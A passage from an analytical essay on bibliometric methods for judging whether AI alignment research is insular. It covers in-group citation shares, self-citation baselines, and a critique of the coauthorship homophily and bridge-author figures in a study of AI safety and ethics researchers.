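NLP's in-group citation share also rose, from 5 percent in 1980 to 20 percent in 2000 and 40 percent in 2020. Wahle and colleagues call this increasing insularity, but they acknowledge that NLP was young and small in the 1980s, and by 2022 its share had only reached the average for the 23 fields. The odds of an in-group reference rose about thirteenfold between 1980 and 2020, from 5:95 to 40:60, so growth could account for the whole increase if NLP's share of the available literature also rose about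 thirteenfold. Wahle and colleagues did not adjust for the growth in publications. They expected that an adjustment would not change their conclusions, but thought it might be worth checking.

A rough calculation from their totals shows that the odds ratio depends heavily on the choice of pool. NLP papers make up 0.04 percent of the 209 million, so a 40 percent in-group share implies an odds ratio of about 1,800. If we restrict the pool to the 15 million computer science papers and count every NLP paper among them, NLP's in-group share rises to about 48 percent but the odds ratio falls to about 180. Most of the first figure reflects how rarely NLP researchers need to cite distant fields such as chemistry. For alignment, the sensible pool is probably machine learning and closely related fields, with separate checks on philosophy and economics.

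The 23 fields themselves are too broad for comparing alignment with machine learning, because papers on both would mostly fall under computer science. An analyst would have to make alignment its own field and split the rest of machine learning into specialities.

The study also provides a benchmark for specialities. Wahle and colleagues sorted NLP papers into subfields by common two-word phrases in their titles, then measured the share of each subfield's citations that went to its own papers. This share was 65.7 percent for machine translation, 49.6 percent for summarisation and 6.1 percent for ethics. The figures are not corrected for size, and sorting by title probably favours papers that focus closely on the topic. Even so, an in-group share of 40 or 50 percent would not by itself set alignment apart from ordinary technical specialities.

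They also found that before 2000, NLP's most cited papers generally drew on a wider range of fields than little-cited papers did, but in the 2010s they drew on a narrower one. It would be worth checking whether the same is true of alignment, since newcomers use a field's best-known papers to learn what they are expected to read.

### The clusters in CSET's Map of Science

The closest thing to a citation map of AI safety research is now several years old. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched the citation clusters in CSET's Map of Science for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system infers what its goal should be from human behaviour or feedback.

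The search began with 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers used one of the keywords and at least half were about AI. Reading titles narrowed the list to 13, and estimating the relevance of a random sample of papers from each cluster narrowed it to eight. The eight contained 15,197 papers: 6,154 in three robustness clusters, 5,004 in two interpretability clusters and 4,039 in three reward learning clusters. All clusters made up mostly of AI papers together contained over 1.9 million papers, so the eight accounted for less than 1 percent of AI research.

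Most of this work looks like ordinary computer science. The largest cluster was almost entirely about adversarial attacks and defences against them. The reward learning clusters all belonged to research on human-robot interaction, and their most cited work was a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations. Toner and Acharya thought much of the research there had motives other than safety, such as making robots respond better to individual users.

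A ninth cluster, which they describe in an appendix, is closer to the community that critics have in mind. It held 1,268 papers on the future and risks of AI, and they judged about 41 percent of them relevant to AI safety. Its most cited works were Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. The cluster missed the main list because fewer than half of its papers were about AI.

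*Concrete Problems* is the surprising member of that group. Its authors were AI researchers who wanted to turn philosophical worries into technical problems their colleagues could work on, yet its citation links placed it with Kurzweil and Bostrom rather than with the technical work on robustness or reward learning. This suggests that, around 2021, the general argument about AI risk and much of the technical work now called AI safety belonged to separate literatures.

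Two literatures can sit in different clusters and still cite each other more than chance predicts, so the clustering doesn't show that researchers in the ninth cluster ignored technical research. The eight technical clusters held about 0.8 percent of the papers in the AI clusters. If 5 percent of the references in the AI risk papers had gone to those eight clusters, that would have been more than six times the rate expected by chance, and the algorithm could still have separated the two literatures. Toner and Acharya do not report how many citations ran between the clusters.

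Another explanation is that the ninth cluster included, besides work on AI risk, papers on futurism, the philosophy of intelligence and public opinion about AI, which have little reason to cite a method for defending image classifiers. The cluster boundaries also changed when CSET updated the map in August 2021, though each original cluster has a close match in the new version. Measuring how separate the literatures were would require counting the references in both directions between the ninth cluster and each of the other eight, correcting the counts for cluster size, and repeating the exercise with the newer clusters.

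### Citations from patents

Patents also cite research papers, which gives a rough indication of whether companies and inventors draw on them. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) points out that little is known about how far companies engage in responsible AI research, and patent citations could help fill that gap. Responsible AI research covers the ethical, social and legal sides of AI, so it only partly overlaps with alignment.

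Patent counts would need the same correction for size. Suppose that patents cited 80 company papers on responsible AI and 7,920 on conventional AI. If responsible AI made up 1 percent of the companies' AI papers, 80 would be the number expected by chance, so the gap would not be evidence of neglect.

Even a corrected count would be hard to interpret. Patents protect inventions, so we would expect them to cite a faster training method more often than a study of discrimination in hiring, however open the researchers were. A low count could mean that responsible AI research has little commercial use, but it wouldn't show whether mainstream researchers read that research.

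### Two communities studying interpretability

The most specific citation complaint against alignment researchers is that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent older methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the history of this complaint in *Mechanistic?*. NLP researchers had been studying the insides of language models since at least 2016, and from 2018 they had a popular workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer.

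This was new in computer vision. In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, where others were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods. Many who followed came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, often because they believed AI threatened human survival. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that popular introductions to the subject often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022.

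When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the workshop, wrote that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of earlier research. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". (Probing means training a small classifier on a model's internal states to find out what information they contain.) *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also records the newcomers' reply that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave.

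NLP researchers, in turn, neglected mechanistic interpretability work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most of this work appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops until mid-2023, and many NLP researchers did not know the community existed. Newcomers to the community may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

None of this evidence includes a count of citations between the two groups, and a few annoyed posts can't show how common the omissions were. Even a count might miss them. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the output. A well-known guide by Neel Nanda credits the technique to a 2022 paper on a model-editing method called ROME, but two other teams had applied it to neural networks in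 2020. Nanda did not class the ROME paper as mechanistic interpretability, so under his classification a reference to it would count as an outside citation. An author who followed the guide would therefore lower the field's share of in-group citations while crediting the wrong people.

A better test would start from the methods. The analyst would collect papers from both communities that use activation patching and check how many cite either of the 2020 papers. If 30 of 100 mechanistic papers and 70 of 100 NLP papers did, the odds of citation would be 5.4 times as high for the NLP papers, a difference far too large to be chance. Because both groups use the same technique, neither could say that the earlier work was off topic. Both communities also use probing and sparse coding, so the same comparison would work there. The test would still need a rule for assigning papers to communities. Saphra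 and Wiegreffe went by the lead authors' background and contacts, which is reasonable for a history but difficult to apply to thousands of papers.

The closest existing count concerns the older community. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers, starting from all papers published between 2018 and 2023 at two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP. Papers on interpretability and analysis were central in the graph, and researchers outside that speciality often cited them. This makes it harder to argue that the earlier work was obscure, at least within NLP. The study also surveyed 138 members of the NLP community and annotated 556 papers by hand. It found that highly influential papers from outside the speciality cited its findings but were not driven by them, which the citation graph alone could not have shown.

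Part of the division is older than mechanistic interpretability. In CSET's map, the most cited paper in the main interpretability cluster was about image models, and a small cluster of NLP papers, some of them on how models represent language, was separate from it. Mainstream machine learning as a whole also drew more on vision than on NLP. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020 cited work from CVPR, a computer vision conference, as cited any one of the ACL conferences. If mainstream papers cited NLP so little, a low rate of citations to alignment would not be unusual for a speciality.

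Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that mechanistic researchers have tried harder to engage with the general machine learning conferences than with the specialised NLP ones. Papers by these researchers might therefore often cite work from NeurIPS and ICML but still overlook the most relevant earlier work. A study that defines the mainstream as the general conferences would make the field look open and would not detect the neglected NLP research.

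### The missing count

We know of no published count of citations between alignment research and mainstream machine learning, though one may exist. Roytburg and Miller considered citation networks for their study of safety and ethics but chose coauthorship instead. They argued that writing a paper together is the most direct sign of collaboration, whereas citations are noisy, run in one direction, and are an imperfect sign of what authors took from a work. They conceded that coauthorship misses researchers' influence on people they have never worked with.

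Measuring coauthorship suits a study of who works with whom, but it doesn't test the original charge of insularity. A professor and an alignment researcher can read each other's work closely for years without writing a paper together. Roytburg and Miller list the one-way nature of citations as a difficulty, but it also lets an analyst distinguish alignment researchers ignoring mainstream work from mainstream researchers ignoring alignment work.

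Noise in the citation data is a more serious objection. It matters less in comparisons across thousands of references if it affects both groups equally, but here it probably doesn't, because databases drop references to forum posts, and alignment papers presumably contain more of those than mainstream papers do. An analyst could estimate how many references are missing from each group by checking the full reference lists of perhaps 200 papers per group against the database.

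The count would use the four-cell table from the start of this section, filled in separately for each year. It should include a second speciality of similar size and age as a benchmark. It would also have to exclude self-citations, which fall in the in-group cell but may only reflect a team continuing its own project.

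## Measuring self-citation

Excluding self-citations requires deciding whether the "self" is an author, an organisation or a community. At the author level, a self-citation is a reference to a work that shares at least one author with the citing paper. At the organisation level, it is a reference to work from the same company, laboratory or university. At the community level, it is a reference to any work in the same field, so the self-citation rate is the same as the in-group citation share.

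Suppose a paper from an alignment laboratory has 40 references. Four (10 percent) share an author with the paper. Ten (25 percent), including those four, came from the same laboratory, and 22 (55 percent), including those ten, are alignment papers. All three percentages are correct self-citation rates, measured at the level of the author, the laboratory and the field, so a rate is meaningless unless its level is given.

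Having all three is useful, though. Without the four references to the authors' own work, the in-group share is 18 out of 36, or 50 percent. Without any references to the laboratory's work, it is 12 out of 30, or 40 percent.

The levels don't always nest. If Chris Olah cited his OpenAI papers after moving to Anthropic, he would be citing himself but not his current organisation.

### References given and citations received

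A self-citation rate can describe the references that authors give or the citations that they receive. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière (2023), in *Are self-citations a normal feature of knowledge accumulation?*, call the first kind self-references and the second self-citations, and complain that many studies confuse them. For example, a paper has a self-reference rate of 10 percent if a tenth of its references are to its authors' own work, and a self-citation rate of 25 percent if five of the 20 papers that cite it share an author with it.

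The share of an author's references that go to their own work is a better measure of insularity than the share of citations received that are self-citations, because authors choose their references but not who cites them. If thousands of outsiders cite an author, self-citations will be a small share of the citations that author receives, even if the author rarely cites anyone else.

The two shares also move in opposite directions over a career. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière analysed 63 million articles and found that the self-citation share of citations received is highest at the start, when few others know the work, and falls sharply for about ten years. The self-citation share of references given starts low, since new authors have little of their own work to cite, and keeps rising. It overtakes the first share six to ten years after the first publication. A field with many newcomers, as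 alignment seems to be, should therefore score high on the first measure and low on the second, whatever its members' citing habits.

Self-citation in papers with several authors can also be counted either by paper or by author pair. King, Bergstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Men Set Their Own Cites High*, give the example of a paper by four people that cites a paper by three, with one person on both. Counted by paper, this is one citation and it is a self-citation, so the rate is 100 percent. Counted by author pair, there are 12 pairs of citing and cited authors and only one links a person to themselves, so the rate is about 8 percent. Counting by paper is fine for judging how a paper was received, but it exaggerates how often individuals cite themselves, because it counts a reference to one author's work as a self-citation by all the coauthors.

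### High rates without a closed circle

Long author lists raise the self-citation rate by chance alone. If a subject has 1,000 papers and everyone picks references from them at random, two people who wrote six of the papers will give 0.6 percent of their references to their own work. A team of 40 whose members wrote 100 of the papers will give 10 percent, the same as the laboratory paper above. *The prevalence of synchronous self-citation practices at the institutional level*, a study of 1,503 articles from an Indian university, found that articles with more coauthors had more self-citations. Glanzel, Thijs and Schubert (2005) suggested refining the usual measure to correct for this.

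A research programme that builds on its own earlier work will also have a high self-citation rate. To see whether authors cite their own work for good reason, Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière compared the abstracts of citing and cited papers. The wording was more similar when authors cited themselves than when they cited others, which suggests that most self-citations are relevant. But the similarity fell sharply among researchers whose own work made up a large share of their references. Continuity therefore seems to explain a moderate self-citation rate better than a very high one.

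When few others study a topic, researchers have little to cite besides their own work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 AI safety papers from 2020 and 1,282 from 2025 at the conferences it covered. An author's three papers would be 9 percent of the 2020 total but 0.2 percent of the 2025 total. We therefore expect self-citation rates to fall as the field grows, even if researchers become no more open to other people's work.

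Finally, some work is only possible at one laboratory. Outsiders cannot study the internal states of a model whose weights a company keeps private, so most follow-up studies will come from the same company and cite its earlier ones. This is also a kind of closure, but it results from limited access to models, not from what people read. An analyst can partly correct for it by comparing the laboratory's self-citation rate with the rate at which outsiders cite it. If 25 percent of a laboratory's references are to its own work, and 15 percent of comparable laboratories' references are to that same work, the excess is ten percentage points.

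### Baselines from other fields

*A standardized citation metrics author database annotated for scientific field* (Ioannidis, Baas and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known baseline. It uses Scopus data to rank scientists on a combination of six citation measures and gives figures for the top 100,000. Its self-citation rate is the share of the citations a scientist receives that are self-citations, and a citation counts as a self-citation if the citing and cited papers share any author. If a paper with 12 authors has 102 citations, and 24 come from papers by at least one of the 12, each author is credited with 78 citations when self-citations are excluded.

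*Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (Frachtenberg, 2023) followed 2,088 papers from 50 conferences held in 2017, on subjects such as operating systems, networks and security. King and colleagues measured the references that papers give, using JSTOR papers that cite other JSTOR papers. Dean Hendrix (2009) studied self-citation at the organisation level, across American research universities, in *Institutional self-citation rates*. *Self-citation pattern among world's top 2 % of the scientists* quotes a rate for whole countries, which shows how much the rate can depend on the level at which it is measured.

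| Source | Level | Direction | Sample | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ioannidis and colleagues | Author | Received | 100,000 top-ranked scientists, 1996–2017 | Median 12.7% |
| Frachtenberg | Author | Received | 2,088 computer systems papers, after five years | Mean 24.1% |
| King and colleagues | Author | Given | 8.2 million references, 1779–2011 | 9.4% |
| Dean Hendrix | University | Received | 96 universities, 2005–2007 | 29% in the first year after publication, 19% in the second |
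| *Self-citation pattern among world's top 2 % of the scientists* | Country | Received | 238 countries, 1996–2017 | 30.24% |

Differences between the samples probably explain part of the gap between the first two rows, in which computer scientists cite themselves twice as much as other scientists. Frachtenberg averaged over papers, including many with few citations, and a paper with two citations, one of them from its own author, scores 50 percent. Among the most cited quarter of the papers in his sample, the average was only about 10 percent. Still, he notes that an earlier Norwegian study also found 24 percent for computer science.

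A paper's age also affects its self-citation rate. In the first few months after publication, most citations to the papers Frachtenberg studied were self-citations, and citations from others became the clear majority only after about a year. If an analyst compared alignment papers from 2026 with mainstream papers from 2022, the alignment papers would look more insular simply because they were newer.

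Ioannidis and Maniadis (2023), in *Quantitative research assessment*, give thresholds for judging whether a self-citation rate is extreme, based on the 2 percent of authors who rank highest in each field. In information and communication technologies, 5 percent of these authors have a rate above 31.4 percent, and 1 percent have a rate above 49.8 percent. The corresponding thresholds in economics and business are 16.6 and 24.2 percent. A rate of 30 percent would therefore be very unusual for a leading economist, but high and still within the normal range for a leading computer scientist. However, these thresholds are based on established researchers, and Ioannidis and Maniadis warn that the median rate for young scientists can be three times that for very senior ones.

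High self-citation rates don't usually explain why a scientist ranks highly. In the 2020 edition of the database, 4.9 percent of scientists in the top 2 percent of their subfield dropped out of that group once self-citations were excluded. *Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Baas, 2020) describes that edition.

All of these figures miss groups whose members cite each other without coauthoring papers. Ioannidis and Maniadis suggest checking how many people an author's citations come from. Normally each citing author accounts for a tiny part of the total, but in a "citation farm" a handful can account for more than half. The same check would be useful in alignment, although a small number of citing authors might only mean that a subject is new.

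In-group citation in AI is also associated with employers and funders. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), Liang, Zhuang and colleagues found an "industry bubble" at AI conferences, where company teams disproportionately cited other company teams. They measured this with a difference-in-differences, which compares each group's preference for its own work with the other group's preference. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another. Since companies do much of the work on alignment, comparing it with university research could make a habit of industry look like a habit of alignment researchers.

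### Forum posts and laboratory pages

Alignment authors often cite their own forum posts, which should count as earlier work just as papers do. The analyst has to match usernames to real names and merge each post with any preprint or conference paper based on it, so that one piece of work doesn't count twice. References to laboratory pages that list no individual authors can count at the organisation level, but at the author level they are best reported separately as unknown.

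Databases mostly leave out references to forum posts, which can raise or lower the measured self-citation rate. Suppose ten of the 40 references in the laboratory paper are to forum posts. If all four of its self-citations are to posts, the database will show none among the remaining 30 references. If none of the four are, it will show four out of 30, or 13 percent instead of 10. Leaving out posts lowers the rate if authors cite themselves more often among posts than among papers, and raises it if they do so less often. Nobody seems to have checked which is true of alignment research.

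Links between posts are also a form of citation. LessWrong keeps no running count of them, according to an answer to *is there a place to find the most cited lw articles*, but a one-off analysis from late 2023, *2022 and all time posts by pingback count*, ranks posts by the number of links from other pages on the site. In a comment on the analysis, one author joked that his own posts would probably all drop off the list if self-citations were excluded. Another person replied that follow-up work that readers vote for is a useful sign of a post's value, even when the author is citing himself.

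The accompanying counts also include a total without the author's own links. 99 of the most-linked posts from 2022, most of them about AI, received 2,479 links, of which 503, or 20 percent, came from the post's own author. About half of those 503 went to 15 posts in two series whose instalments link to each other, one on brain-like AI and one on virtues such as caution. For the other 84 posts, 11 percent of links came from the post's own author.

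This is a rate for links received, and it is not far from the baselines for papers. But the comparison is rough, because adding a link takes no effort and a series may link to all its parts in a table of contents. The selection of posts also affects the rate in both directions. Popular posts attract more links from other people, which lowers it, but linking to one's own post helps to get it onto the list, which raises it. The counts also can't show whether the community is closed, since they only include links from within the site.

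### Getting a rate for alignment research

No one appears to have published a self-citation rate for alignment papers, laboratories or the Alignment Forum as a whole, though the calculation isn't difficult. Frachtenberg extracted the reference list from each paper's PDF and searched every reference for the authors' surnames. This method doesn't depend on a database's coverage, and it catches forum posts if the reference list gives the author's real name. It produces false matches for common surnames and misses authors omitted under "et al.", so a person should check a sample.

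Navaie's protocol for studying research norms would be a reasonable model for that sample. It calls for at least 30 alignment papers across four areas (training with human feedback, safety evaluation, mechanistic interpretability and robustness), with two people coding each paper.

Each alignment paper then needs to be matched with a mainstream paper from the same year and type of venue. The two papers should have a similar number of authors, who have written a similar number of earlier papers and work for the same kind of employer. The type of venue matters because *On the categorization of scientific citation profiles in computer sciences* (2015) found that self-citation affects conference papers the most. Ideally, the matched papers would also come from specialities about as small and young as alignment.

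A hypothetical sample of 200 such pairs, with 40 references per paper, would have 8,000 references on each side. If the alignment papers contain 960 self-citations (12 percent) and the matched papers contain 720 (9 percent), the odds that a reference is a self-citation are 1.4 times as high in alignment, and each alignment paper has on average 1.2 more self-citations. To test whether this difference could be due to chance, the analyst should resample whole pairs of papers rather than single references, because a few teams may account for most of the self-citations.

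The result would also show how much of the in-group share comes from teams continuing their own projects. In the earlier example, 40 percent of the references in alignment papers were to alignment work, and the odds ratio was 33. If 12 percent of all references in these papers were to their authors' own alignment papers, removing those would lower the in-group share to about 32 percent and the odds ratio to about 23. Self-citation at that rate would explain some, but not most, of the preference for alignment work.

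## Measuring who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller used coauthorship rather than citations to study the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, and reported that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between researchers on the same side. To judge that figure, we need to know how analysts build a coauthorship network and what the percentage would be if nobody preferred their own side.

### From a list of papers to a network

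Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* built coauthorship networks for physics, biomedicine and computer science, using papers from 1995 to 1999. A program goes through the papers one at a time, adding a point for each new author and a line between every two people who wrote a paper together.

To allow for errors in matching names, Newman built each network twice. One version identified authors by surname and first initial, which merges some different people, and the other by surname and all initials, which splits some people in two. In the computer science database, the largest connected group contained 61 percent of authors in the first version and 53 percent in the second. Reporting both figures is an easy way to show how much a result depends on how names are matched. He also limited the data to five years, partly because the network changes as people enter and leave a field.

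A paper with n authors produces n(n − 1)/2 links between pairs of coauthors. Five authors make 10 links and 60 authors make 1,770, so one 60-author report counts as much as 177 five-author papers, though many of its authors may hardly know each other. Analysts therefore give each link a weight. Newman's method adds 1/(n − 1) to the link between two people for each paper they wrote together, so each author's links from a single paper add up to one. *The relationship between acquaintanceship and coauthorship in scientific collaboration networks* (2011), which covers 391 researchers, uses a similar method because people collaborate more closely on papers with few authors and know each other better when they have written several papers together. A milder version divides by the square root of n − 1.

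| Weight of each link | Total from a 5-author paper | Total from a 60-author paper | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unweighted) | 10 | 1,770 | 177 |
| 1/√(n − 1) | 5 | 230 | 46 |
| 1/(n − 1) | 2.5 | 30 | 12 |

Even the strictest of these gives the long paper 12 times as much weight as the short one. If a few reports with long author lists dominate a network, it is worth checking whether the results hold without them.

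### Homophily and assortativity

Homophily is the share of coauthorship links that join two members of the same group. Like the in-group citation share, it means little until we compare it with what chance would produce. That depends on each group's share of the link ends, where each link has one end per author. If each of two groups holds half of the ends, random mixing puts both ends of a link in the same group 50 percent of the time (0.5² + 0.5²). If one group holds 90 percent of the ends, random mixing gives 82 percent (0.9² + 0.1²), so a homophily of 80 percent is slightly less than chance.

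The assortativity coefficient makes this correction:

r = (observed homophily − expected homophily) / (1 − expected homophily)

It is 0 if people mix at random and 1 if no link crosses between groups. It is 0.6 in the first case above and −0.11 in the second.

The coefficient always refers to a particular attribute, so the same group of people can score high on one and low on another. *Collaboration in sensor network research* (2009) calculated it separately for authors' academic affiliation, department, position and country of origin. Newman's *Mixing patterns in networks* also applied the idea to the number of links each person has. A positive value then means that well-connected people tend to work with each other, which doesn't show whether a field is closed.

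Because the coefficient is an average, it can also hide large differences within a network. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) illustrates this with five networks of 40 points and 160 links. All five have an assortativity of exactly 0, but the patterns around individual points differ greatly from one network to another. A field could likewise score close to 0 even if one team wrote only with its own members, as long as many other teams wrote with outsiders.

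### Paths and bridges

The distance between two authors is the number of links, or hops, on the shortest path between them. A weighted version shortens the links between people who have worked together more, so two people with four joint papers might be a quarter of a hop apart. If two groups are separate, paths between them should be longer than paths within them. However, average path length includes only pairs that are connected by some path. If half of one group had no connection to the other group, the average would leave out those pairs and could be misleadingly short. It helps to also report the share of all pairs who can reach each other within a given number of hops.

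A bridge author lies on many of the shortest coauthorship paths between two groups. Bridge concentration is the share of those paths that pass through the busiest authors, for example the top 1 percent. If it is very high, contact between the groups may depend on a few people.

An author with only one paper can never be a bridge between other authors, because that author's coauthors all worked on the same paper and are already linked directly. An analyst can therefore drop such authors without lengthening any path among the rest.

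### Two ways to randomise a network

To find out whether a measure is higher than expected by chance, analysts compare it with its value in many randomised networks. One null model keeps every link in place but randomly reassigns the "safety" and "ethics" labels among authors, in their original proportions. If a result is just as strong with the shuffled labels, it doesn't depend on who belongs to which group.

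Another null model rewires the links by swapping the ends of two at a time, so that Ana–Ben and Chloe–Dev become Ana–Dev and Chloe–Ben, and repeating this thousands of times. Everyone keeps the same number of coauthors, but the coauthors are now random.

Rewiring is a rather easy test to pass, because real coauthorship networks in any field will differ from rewired ones. Five people who write a paper together are all linked to one another, and rewiring scatters those ten links across the network. A fairer test would keep each paper's number of authors and each author's number of papers, and shuffle only who wrote which paper.

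Shuffling labels has a different weakness. It treats an author's label and coauthorship links as independent, which they aren't if both come from the same papers.

### What the 83.1 percent counts

Roytburg and Miller scored the 4,564 authors in their network the same way they scored papers, but combined the keywords from all of each author's papers. They classified 1,233 authors as pure safety, 1,003 as pure ethics, and 2,328, or 51 percent, as mixed. The version published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) gives the same figures as the 2025 preprint.

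Homophily was 83.1 percent in the network as a whole. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5 percent were to other safety authors, and the figure for ethics was 68.2 percent. The overall figure is higher than both group figures because a link between a safety author and an ethics author counts against each group's rate but is counted only once in the overall rate.

We can use this to check how Roytburg and Miller treated mixed authors, which neither version of their paper explains. A rate of 73.5 percent means 2.77 safety–safety links for every link between the groups, and 68.2 percent means 2.14 ethics–ethics links. Together that is 4.92 same-side links for every crossing link, or 83.1 percent of all links, which matches the reported overall rate to the first decimal. The same arithmetic also works for the rates they report after removing authors from the network. So they must have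 calculated the rates with only two groups and no separate group for mixed authors.

Roytburg and Miller must have assigned mixed authors to either safety or ethics, presumably by whether their score was above or below one half. If they had left the mixed authors out, 100 percent of the links should have fallen within one side, but about 17 percent crossed. An author is pure safety only if none of their papers matched an ethics keyword, and pure ethics only if none matched a safety keyword. Every paper in the corpus matched at least one keyword, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which cannot be right if so many of the authors are mixed.

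With two groups, the link counts imply that random mixing would give a homophily of 50.6 percent, and the numbers of pure authors on each side give almost the same result. The assortativity relative to that baseline is about 0.66, which is high. Random mixing would give rates of 38 percent for safety and 29 percent for ethics, and each group's actual rate is about twice that or more.

### How much of it is built in

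An author's label and coauthor links come from the same papers, so two people who share a paper will tend to have similar labels whether or not they prefer coauthors from their own field. To see how large this effect can be, suppose every author writes two papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and nobody chooses coauthors by field. If an author has one paper of each kind, another coin toss decides the author's label.

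Suppose two people wrote a safety paper together, and each wrote one other paper with different people. Each person's other paper has an even chance of being about safety. If it is, that person counts as a safety author, and if it isn't, they still have an even chance of being counted as one. Each person therefore has a 75 percent chance of being labelled a safety author. The chance that both get the same label is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 percent, whereas shuffling the labels would give a baseline of 50 percent.

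Teams that stay together raise the figure further. Two people who wrote their only two papers together have identical scores, so they must be on the same side. If half of the links were of this kind, homophily would be about 81 percent, close to the published figure, even if nobody chose coauthors by field.

Real authors specialise, so the model exaggerates. If authors' papers were random draws from Roytburg and Miller's corpus, 59 percent of authors with two papers and 81 percent of those with three would be mixed, but the actual figure for all authors with two or more papers was 51 percent. The model still shows that shuffled labels are the wrong baseline for this kind of network.

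Their second network is less vulnerable to this problem. It links two papers if they have an author in common. Each paper's label depends only on its own keywords, so sharing an author does not force two papers to have the same label. Homophily in this network was 71.2 percent. The group rates imply that random mixing would give about 52 percent, so assortativity is about 0.40, well below the 0.66 for authors. Roytburg and Miller think the papers look more integrated because a few people write on both sides and connect many papers. That may be part of the reason, but the built-in similarity between coauthors would produce the same difference.

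An assortativity of 0.40 still indicates a real division, though it mostly shows that people who write one safety paper tend to write another. Prolific authors also influence the figure heavily, since someone with 20 papers creates 190 links between those papers.

There are two ways to remove the built-in homophily from the author network. An analyst could shuffle the scores among the papers, recalculate every author's label, and see how much homophily remains. Or they could take the labels from each author's earlier papers and the links from later ones, so that no paper counts towards both. Roytburg and Miller link to their code and filtered data in the published version, which should make the first test fairly easy.

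### Do a few authors hold the two sides together?

The top 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite and is extremely fragile. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85 percent of the bridging to 5 percent of *papers*, but the figures in the body are for authors. To test their conclusion, they removed authors in order of their number of links, then did the same in both kinds of randomised network.

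| Authors removed | Top 1%: real | Top 1%: shuffled labels | Top 1%: rewired | Top 5%: real | Top 5%: shuffled labels | Top 5%: rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the same people still lay on 52.9 percent of the paths between the two arbitrary groups, compared with 58.0 percent for the real ones. They have so many coauthors that they lie on paths to almost everyone. Only the difference of 5.1 percentage points, which is statistically significant, concerns safety and ethics specifically. For the top 5 percent, the difference is 1.7 points.

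The 0.0 percent after 100 removals is easy to misread. bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, reports that connectivity between the communities drops to zero when the top 1 percent of bridge authors are gone. But paths between the two sides clearly remained, because the top 5 percent of authors still lay on 81.8 percent of them. The likely explanation is that the top 1 percent is a fixed list of about 46 names, and by the hundredth removal everyone on it has gone. People who are no longer in the network can't be on any path, which is why the shuffled and rewired networks also show 0.0 percent. (If the list and the order of removal had matched perfectly, the figure would have reached zero after 50 removals, so the two rankings probably differ a little.)

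Roytburg and Miller also write that the drop "far outpaces the decay in our null models", but their figures don't support this. Between 0 and 200 removals, the share for the top 5 percent fell by 37 points in the real network, compared with 39 in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with rewired links. The 2025 abstract stated that removing a few authors or papers dramatically increases segregation. The published abstract omits that sentence, but the text still includes the claim of extreme fragility.

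Homophily rose from 83.1 to 90.7 percent after the 400 authors with the most links were removed, which is better evidence that prolific authors matter. These people do seem to connect the two sides. But someone with 20 papers has had 20 chances to use a keyword from the other list, so we'd expect prolific authors to have mixed scores anyway. A direct test of fragility would count how many safety–ethics pairs and how many same-side pairs can no longer reach each other after the removals.

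### Distances between the two sides

Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that average path lengths within and between the two fields look similar. They rely instead on the distribution of weighted distances, which are longer between the fields than within them, and on the share of pairs who can reach each other within a fixed number of hops:

| Hops | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
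| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At three hops, safety–ethics pairs are the least likely to connect, as one would expect if the fields were separate. At five hops, however, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs connect, compared with 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics. Roytburg and Miller compare the 16.9 percent with the average of the within-safety and within-ethics rates, 19.3 percent, and report a significant gap of 2.4 points. At seven hops the gap is 1.0 point and no longer significant. Averaging hides the fact that ethics authors are hard to reach from either field, perhaps because they write in smaller or more scattered teams. Since pairs within ethics connect even less often than safety–ethics pairs, the 16.9 percent alone doesn't show that the two fields are separate.

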